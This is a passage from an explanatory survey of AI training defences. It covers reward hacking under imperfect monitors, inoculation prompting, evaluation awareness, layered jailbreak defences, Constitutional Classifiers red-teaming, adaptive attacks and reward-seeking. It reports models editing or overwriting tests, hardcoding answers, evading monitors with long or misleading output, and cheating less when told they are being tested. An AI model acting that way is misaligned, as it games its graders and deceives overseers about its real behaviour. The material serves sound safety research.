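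Most runs either stayed clean or broke out to hack rates of 40–60%. Hacking passed 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

#### Why screening leaked

Hacking gradually increased even when screening used perfect labels, which should have removed every hack from training. The screen let through correct answers that also replaced the tests, because the researchers didn't define these as hacks. These answers earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the replacement of tests. A penalty discouraged hacks directly, and the habit of replacing tests while answering correctly did not grow in the same way.

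Screening also leaves less data for each update, so the hacks that the monitor misses make up a larger share of it. If the monitor misses ten hacks in a step of 256 attempts, they are about 4% of the data when it discards nothing and about 18% when it discards 200 other attempts. In one screening run with the judge, the monitor came to discard nearly everything, and the few hacks it missed then spread quickly.

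#### What a penalty costs

The main drawback of a penalty is that it also applies to correct code that the monitor wrongly flags. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, so the penalty makes every part of that code less likely. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained with a penalty.

A penalty can also be too small. A passing answer in this experiment earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and a flagged answer kept only the 0.5. In the run that broke out, the monitor caught 90% of hacks, so a hack earned on average

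0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest failure earned only 0.5, so training still favoured the hack on problems the model couldn't solve. Wong and colleagues calculated that a penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1. A larger penalty would also have made each false alarm more harmful.

#### Which errors matter

The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but it worked better as a penalty than degraded labels that were 90% accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest that it may have detected early signs of hacking before a full hack appeared. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a penalty works because it combines missed hacks with false alarms. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Catching those hacks provided most of the protection, while the judge's many false alarms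 damaged learning.

With perfect labels, both defences produced models that programmed better than models trained with the loophole closed. The researchers couldn't explain this. Perhaps models waste some effort trying to game the tests even when no attempt can succeed.

Models may also have learned to evade the monitors. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one run, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was often wrong. In another, answers contained more code comments, some of them misleading. There were too few runs to tell whether training selected these changes because they fooled the monitor.

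Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can miss a hack if the reasoning looks innocent. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring effort instead. The method cuts the reasoning short at different points and checks how early the partial reasoning is enough to earn a high reward. An exploit usually takes less work than the task, so a high reward after very little reasoning is suspicious. An easy task would also need little reasoning, though, and the method would presumably struggle with an exploit that takes as much work as an honest solution.

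### When a penalty backfires

The calculation for the Qwen run applies more widely. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability s and earns 1 if it does. A hack earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −c if the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d. On average, the hack earns 1 − d(1 + c), so it pays better than honest work whenever

d < (1 − s)/(1 + c).

If honest work succeeds 40% of the time and a detected hack earns −1, hacking earns more on average than honest work whenever the monitor catches fewer than 30% of hacks. At 20% detection, for instance, a hack earns 0.6 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.4.

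| Honest success rate | Hacking pays below this detection rate if c = 1 | The same if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 15.8% |
| 0% | 50% | 16.7% |

A monitor that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore fail on hard ones. Raising the penalty lowers the required detection rate, but false alarms offset part of that reduction. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest attempts and each one receives a reward of −5, the required detection rate at 40% honest success rises from 10% to 19%.

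Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training against an imperfect monitor can make a model less safe the longer it goes on. Training rewards whatever the monitor misses, so the detection rate can fall over time. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of edits to test files but only 10% of hardcoded answers. With a penalty of c = 1, editing earns −0.8 on average and hardcoding earns 0.8, twice as much as honest work that succeeds 40% of the time. Training then moves the model from editing tests to hardcoding answers. The number of flagged attempts falls, and the developer may conclude that the penalty has worked.

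Baum thinks such training can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. Better monitors would help, but by this argument the model would still have an incentive to find hacks they miss. This is a theoretical result about what reward optimisation favours, and a particular training run may end before the model finds such a hack.

*hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty equal to a monitor's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight. Strong penalties suppressed hacking, but with a weight of 1, 30–39% of passing answers were still hacks after 120 steps. At that weight, a hack scored the same as an honest failure if the monitor was sure about it, and higher if the monitor was less sure. With a weight of 0.5, the share of passing answers that were hacks was 53% for one monitor and 81% for another.

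In *Countdown-Code*, penalties reduced hacking even though a caught hack always scored more than an honest failure. Khalifa and colleagues caught every hack and subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from its reward. Hacking fell below 20%, and the largest penalties worked best. However, the model could solve many of these puzzles honestly, and an honest solution earned the full point. The penalty also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems not used in training, from 38% to 15% of passing answers on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

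#### Tasks with no honest solution

If a bug can't be fixed, honest work earns nothing. When the only punishment for a detected hack is losing the reward for that task, the extra penalty c is zero. A hack then earns 1 − d on average, where d is the probability of detection, which is more than zero unless detection is certain. Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face breach, where many of the tasks may have been impossible, stopping earned no credit, and the worst punishment the agents expected was disqualification from the task, so attacking could not lower their scores.

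Their analysis also shows that heavier auditing can deter some misconduct but lead agents that still misbehave to hide it better. The share of those agents that get caught can then fall as audits increase. If an agent can destroy the evidence easily enough, no penalty or audit frequency will deter every agent.

One of their remedies is to reward the assistant for stopping. In the coding practice, it might receive 0.2 for reporting that it couldn't find a fix. With c = 1, hacking an impossible task then has a lower expected reward than stopping once the chance of detection exceeds 40%, compared with 50% without this reward. However, the assistant may give up on any bug it expects to fix less than 20% of the time, including the difficult ones it most needs to practise.

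### Lowering the credit for shortcuts

Wu and Tang's own defence, Advantage Modification, adjusts the reward for an attempt in proportion to how much the network's internal activity looks like a shortcut. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, mostly about everyday situations such as customer support tickets and surveys. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in the network's activity between the two sentences over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut direction", which correctly separated the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

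During training, the method measures how strongly each attempt lines up with the shortcut direction. It then calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the attempt exceeds the average for its group. An attempt with a z below zero keeps its reward. For the others, the more successful of two versions changes the reward to

new reward = old reward × (1 − α·σ(z)),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and σ(z) is a curve that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. GRPO then calculates the advantages from these new rewards.

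In this experiment a successful hack earned 3.5 points and a failed attempt 0.5. With α = 1, a hack with z = 1 scores about 0.9 points, still more than a failed attempt. With α = 2, the same hack scores about −1.6. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, while raising it further made little difference. The other version of the method subtracts α × z from the reward, so a hack with z = 1 still earns 1.5 points at α = 2.

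Wu and Tang compared both versions with activation steering, which changes the network's internal activity while it writes. Developers can steer a finished model, but here the researchers used steering to remove the shortcut component while the model was generating its training attempts.

| Defence during training | Phi-4-mini hack rate | Phi-4-mini problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B problems solved |
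|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Activation steering | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The models could overwrite the tests when the researchers measured hack rates, but not when the researchers measured solve rates. Training without the loophole gave solve rates of 15.2% and 6.8%, so the best version recovered most of the lost ability. Wu and Tang think steering did worse because it is not part of the weight update, so the model can learn a way around the blocked direction.

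Even the best result leaves a lot of hacking. This may be partly because the method compares attempts only within their group. If all 16 attempts at a problem are hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward, and training reinforces them. The experiments also covered only two small models from 2024 and one exploit. A larger model trained for longer might learn hacks that score very low along the shortcut direction.

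### Inoculation prompting

The defences described so far try to make hacking less rewarding. Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged. Instead, the developer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the hack, so that hacking complies with the instructions, and removes it at deployment.

Suppose the prompt for the leap-year task included a line saying that the assistant may change the tests. The assistant would then be following instructions if it changed them. Training would raise the probability of test editing when that line is present, and the developer hopes that the probability stays low when it is absent. Nothing guarantees this, because the same weights produce the behaviour in both cases.

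A strong instruction can also reduce how much training reinforces the hack. If the instruction already makes the model hack successfully in 99% of attempts, nearly all scores are equal, and GRPO's formula gives each hack an advantage of only about 0.1. However, the model also gets little practice at honest work, because almost every attempt is a hack.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method in *Countdown-Code*. They added a few lines to the training prompt, telling the model that it could replace the check with one that always passes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of attempts during training. Once the researchers removed the lines, both models almost completely stopped hacking. However, honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Reward penalties and filtered examples preserved it better.

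Wong and colleagues got much less consistent results with Qwen 3 4B. After inoculation, some runs showed little hacking once the instruction was removed, but others had learned the hack almost completely. Their most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, as the *Countdown-Code* prompt did, but it also harmed coding ability the most.

A developer who can describe a loophole can usually close it, so inoculation would be most useful against exploits that nobody has found yet. This requires a general instruction, such as permission to do whatever passes the tests. Wong and colleagues note that adding an explicit description greatly reduces the wider benefits of the method. After release, an instruction similar to the one used in training can also bring the hacking back.

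Neither experiment settles how useful the method is for large models. Wong and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation kept reward hacking from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour. A developer might reasonably use inoculation for that purpose and rely on penalties to prevent the hacking itself.

### Checking whether a repair worked

A falling hack rate during training is weak evidence that the model has stopped hacking, since the model may have learned to evade the monitor used to measure it. The developer needs tests that played no part in training. For the coding assistant, these could be hidden tests for new bugs, run with the test files unlocked again. If the files stay locked, a low hack rate may only mean that the assistant could not edit them.

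It also helps to test a repair on exploits it wasn't aimed at. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted exploits in realistic coding and command-line tasks so that software could detect their use without a person or a language model as judge. Researchers can also use the tasks to test whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits that the warning doesn't mention. However, planted exploits have to be findable, and the ones that worry developers most may look quite different.

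A harder problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Baum warns that a model able to distinguish safety training from task training can learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. The model would then behave well in the settings the developer uses to look for bad behaviour.

A small November 2026 study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a difference of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting shortcut, but in 7% when peralice stated at the top of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

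The study took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison used a single task, chosen because Fable 5.2 cheated on it, and few real tests are so easy to recognise as tests. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some of the cheating was easy to miss. In a few transcripts that first looked like grader errors, the model had described its solution using numbers that didn't match its code.

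cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much.

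A developer can estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without a statement that they are part of an evaluation. If the coding assistant edits tests in 34% of ordinary attempts and 7% of announced ones, 34% is the better estimate of what programmers will see. Even that may be too low, because the model can recognise some evaluations without being told. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they seldom show reliably whether the assistant cheated, so somebody still has to check a sample of its repairs by hand.

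## Defences that act on prompts and responses

Even if hidden tests and checks on real use confirm that the coding assistant no longer edits tests, the developer still has to deal with the user who wants a program that encrypts other people's files. That user can try hundreds of wordings after release, so a hosted service usually puts several layers of defence between the request and a harmful answer.

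### One request, several layers

The user has dropped the plain request and now claims to teach a security course. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or responses and blocks harmful ones, may check the prompt first. It can recognise familiar tricks, such as a request in a standard encoding. But this prompt asks for an exercise on searching folders, which looks harmless, and the model has not yet written a response for the classifier to check.

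The prompt then reaches the assistant, which may refuse. The assistant has the whole conversation in its context and probably has more knowledge of malware than the classifier. But its refusal training is patchy, as described earlier, and doesn't cover some wordings.

A classifier can also check the response as the assistant writes it and stop it partway through. This catches harmful answers to harmless-looking prompts. But it can miss an answer in disguised language, or code that does no damage until the user combines it with the other pieces of a program.

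Account checks cover a longer period, so they may catch a dozen blocked requests in an hour, or three exercises that each looked acceptable but fit together into ransomware. A new account has no history, though, and an attacker who succeeds early may never develop a suspicious one. Finally, when somebody discovers a jailbreak that got past all these defences, the developer can fix the gap.

| Layer | What it works from | What it tends to miss | Can it change without retraining the assistant? |
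|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The prompt, before any answer exists | Requests that look harmless or arrive in pieces | Yes |
| Refusal by the assistant | The whole conversation | Wordings that refusal training didn't cover | Only slightly, through the system prompt |
| Response classifier | The answer as it appears | Disguised answers and harmless-looking pieces | Yes |
| Account checks and bans | Many conversations from one account | New accounts and early successes | Yes |
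| Repair | Jailbreaks that somebody has found | Jailbreaks that nobody has reported | Often, by updating a classifier |

Most of these layers disappear if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the assistant on their own computer can leave out the classifiers and needs no account. Artificial Analysis' safety ranking, *Toward a safer future* (2026), reflects this by testing proprietary models through their developers' own services but running open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could. Refusals alone can be very weak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in 98–100% of tests in every domain they tried.

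Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, work by FAR.AI led OpenAI and Google to make fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any changes.

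A fix can also be too narrow. Companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying technique often still works when reworded. For this reason, the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, adapts public jailbreaks instead of copying them, and recommends turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template and testing it in combination with others.

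### Training the model on attacks

The assistant's own refusals depend on its weights, so strengthening them takes more training. Developers can train the assistant on attacks or teach it to reason about its rules before it answers. They do both before release, although the jailbreaks these methods guard against come afterwards. Developers can also wait until after release to address a failure that began in training. For example, a check on the assistant's edits could stop it from changing a customer's test files.

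The simplest form of adversarial training is to collect successful jailbreaks and teach the model to refuse them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that this defence always lags behind new attacks. They instead have one model play both attacker and defender during training.

In each round, the attacker receives a request and rewrites it, trying to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. A harmful request might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and separate models judge whether the rewritten prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender is rewarded for safe answers and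 for refusing only when it should. The attacker's reward is the opposite, so it also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request. This keeps the defender from doing well by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds safely to every prompt. In the proof, a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores below 0. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

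Real training may never reach this point. The proof also defines a safe response as one that a reward model scores as safe, so any mistake by the reward model undermines the guarantee. In experiments across five Llama and Qwen models, the method still cut attack success by up to 95% in models that had already had safety training. It also kept the attacks varied, whereas the attacks from an attacker trained against a fixed defender narrowed to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

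Training on attacks can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *CHASE* (2026) trained a defender on attacks that another model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and reports that the resistance carried over to other kinds of attack. But the defender also refused harmless fiction, role play and games, because many jailbreaks use the same framing. *CHASE* treats these refusals as part of the method's strength, but they could be a problem for novelists and real security teachers.

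Generating attacks as text also takes a lot of computation and can never cover every attack. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) is part of a line of research that simulates jailbreaks by altering the network's internal activity during training, instead of searching for a prompt each time.

### Training the model to reason about its rules

Ordinary refusal training leaves a model to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI first trained the model to be helpful, without safety material. It then put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, had the model reason about requests and answer them, and filtered the results with a reward model given the policy. OpenAI removed the policy from the prompts before training on these examples,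 so the model had to learn to recall it. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model as the grader.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payments with a simple letter substitution. The o1 model decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies the trick, goes through the policy and refuses. This suggests how the method could reduce mismatched generalisation, by turning unfamiliar text into an ordinary request. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than earlier models at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

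Smaller models can also learn to reason about a policy by imitation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a stronger model reasons with the policy in its prompt and a weaker model trains on the results. It also reports that larger teacher models gave safer examples.

The reasoning itself may contribute less to whether a model refuses than it appears to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier used a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. When the researchers kept the first fifth of the reasoning unchanged and had the model generate the rest repeatedly, the outcome was nearly always the same.

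Ri and colleagues also compared the models with and without reasoning. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome either way, and reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Existing methods for making models deliberate more about safety mostly made them refuse more.

The researchers point out that an early decision can still be a good one, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Training on policy reasoning could improve a model's first reaction even if the reasoning afterwards changes little. But the results weaken the case for treating a long passage about the rules as evidence that the model weighed them. The largest of these models has about 20 billion parameters, and leading proprietary models may behave differently.

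### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A constitution for the coding assistant might permit lessons on how encryption works and forbid programs that lock other people's files.

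Developers use the rules to generate training data. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers in each category. Other software translates and paraphrases them or adds known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised versions. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The training data includes harmless prompts and answers to help limit false alarms. If a new danger appears, the developers can revise the rules and generate new data without changing the model that the classifiers protect.

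One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the response and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response there.

#### The red-teaming exercise

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype (red teaming). It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and told them how the system was built. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking the system, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

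A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model would typically include. None of the 113 reports contained at least half of that detail for all ten questions, and none matched an unguarded model's level of detail on more than five.

The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Others produced answers so long that they matched many points on the list. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The prize for a high score had encouraged people to game an imperfect grader, just as training can encourage a model to do so. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

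The prototype was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then built a more usable version focused on chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it, including kinds of attack absent from its training data. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and more noticeably on chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

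People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the low refusal rate comes from a later version that they did not specifically target. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak in the first generation of classifiers.

#### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a harmless-looking document and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. A classifier that checks only the answer may then fail to flag it.

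In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This more than halved the rate at which red teamers found serious weaknesses, but it used 50% more compute. To reduce that, they first screened exchanges with a classifier that needs less compute and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

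The final system's first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word wouldn't block an answer. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores.

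| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attack queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% more computation and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the first generation's 0.38%. But a version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the side-by-side comparison, so much of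 that drop probably came from something other than the new architecture.

The final system clearly uses less compute. The evidence that it protects better is weaker, because it rests on very few successful attacks. If the final system were as weak as the older design, attackers would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties between exercises. Expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

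### How much a second layer adds

Suppose the coding assistant refuses 95% of jailbreak attempts, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges. If their errors are independent, the classifier stops 95% of whatever gets past the assistant, and the share that passes both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

By the repetition formula given earlier, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9975⁵⁰⁰, or about 71%. The classifier still helps a great deal. Adding it to the assistant raises the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success from 14 to 277, which gives the account checks time to work.

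It is optimistic to assume that the assistant and the classifier make independent errors, because a disguise that fools the assistant may also fool a classifier built from a similar model. If the classifier catches only half of the attempts that get past the assistant, 2.5% of attempts succeed, and the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 28 attempts. Testing the classifier separately would not reveal this problem, because it could still catch 95% of harmful exchanges overall.

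Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed against a sample of their red teamers' prompts. Attack success was about 16% with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with a prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Attack success was low even without safeguards because participants had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained much of the forbidden detail. Refusal training added little, probably because the participants were already trying to get around it.

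Layers that use different information should make fewer of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with the better of those classifiers also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

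A classifier also has to leave ordinary users alone, and harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces

- 950 correct flags, and
- 9,999 false alarms, which is 0.1% of 9,999,000.

Only 950 of the 10,949 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise that share only to 9.1%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% of harmless requests would raise it to nearly half.

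This is another reason to use classifiers in sequence. Suppose a second classifier checks only the 10,949 flagged requests, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 900 correct flags and 100 false alarms remain. The share of flags that are correct rises to 90%, while the share of harmful requests caught falls from 95% to about 90%. As before, this assumes the two classifiers' errors are independent. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

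The same arithmetic applies to bans. If one flag were enough to close an account, most of the people banned would be innocent. Several flags on the same account are much better evidence. If false alarms occur at random, a programmer who sends 1,000 harmless requests can expect one, and has about a 0.4% chance of five or more. Someone who sends 20 harmful requests can expect 19 flags. But false alarms aren't random. Someone who teaches computer security will trigger many more than average, so a sensible company would have a person review the account before closing it.

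### Testing against an attacker who adapts

These catch rates depend on which attacks the developer tested. Real attackers will try prompts outside any fixed collection, so a defence that blocks the whole collection can look stronger than it is. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response.

The difference can be very large. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 on how well they resisted two groups of largely fixed attacks and PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts as it goes.

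| Model | Known jailbreaks | Encoded requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

On the fixed attacks alone, all five models look about equally safe. Two Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 on the adaptive attack, better than Claude. These scores measure resistance to only one adaptive method, and another might succeed more often against the same models.

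Published defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. NIST warns that evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular defences. It recommends red-teaming competitions, in which people attack real models and defences.

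Adaptive testing costs more than fixed testing, and its results are harder to compare because one defence may face a more skilled attacker than another, or the same attacker for longer. Anthropic's red-teaming exercises have this drawback. A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, which makes it useful for finding weak defences but less useful for showing that a defence is strong.

### What it cost to break four leading models

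FAR.AI's comparison of July 2026 is a large fixed test. The researchers built jailbreaks by combining 67 basic techniques, many of them adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled another 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They first tried every combination on eight requests in each domain, and ran larger tests only on those that worked at least half the time. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

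| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The figures for Grok and Gemini are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures for Claude and GPT are only statistical lower bounds. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all combinations would work. An attacker choosing at random would therefore expect to try more than 330 combinations to find one that works, and the lower bound is the cost of trying that many.

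These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyber. A second method models an attacker who needs just one reliable jailbreak, and it adjusts for near-duplicates among the successes. It gives $206 for the same domain. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

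Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four weaker models. Ten of the expert combinations had worked in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Its developer had evidently improved the defences in biology but not in general.

The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, so the true counts may be higher. More importantly, FAR.AI left out attacks that query a model repeatedly and learn from its responses, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show how well those models would resist an adaptive attacker. This limit matters less for the Grok and Gemini results, because a model that fails against fixed attacks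 will not do better against someone who can adapt them.

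## How one kind of failure can lead to the other

The defences described so far deal with the two failures separately. But training shapes how a model responds to every prompt, so what the coding assistant learned from a flawed grader can affect how it responds to an unusual prompt months later. Researchers have found several such connections, some much better supported than others. The evidence ranges from checkpoints of a leading company's reasoning model to small models that researchers deliberately taught to misbehave.

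### Models that work for the grader

Besides a habit of editing tests, the coding practice may have taught the assistant to work out what the grader checks and supply that, whatever the programmer asked for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. "Grader" here includes the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches the model after release.

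An assistant can reward hack without seeking reward. For example, it can skip every difficult test out of habit, without representing the grader. Reward-seeking is hard to see because a reward-seeking assistant does honest work as long as it believes that honest work earns the reward. When the grader rewards what the programmer wants, an assistant that serves the grader behaves exactly like one that serves the programmer.

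A model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so reading the reasoning won't reveal every such case. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed by training it on invented documents. A language model wrote thousands of news articles, company memos and academic papers set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They don't show AI models adopting a style, because the trained model could have copied it. The researchers trained one copy of the model on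 these documents and a second copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

Let f be a feature such as list comprehensions, and ¬f its opposite. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of the model's answers that have feature f when the model believes that the grader, G, rewards f and another party, D, prefers ¬f. The measure is

grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

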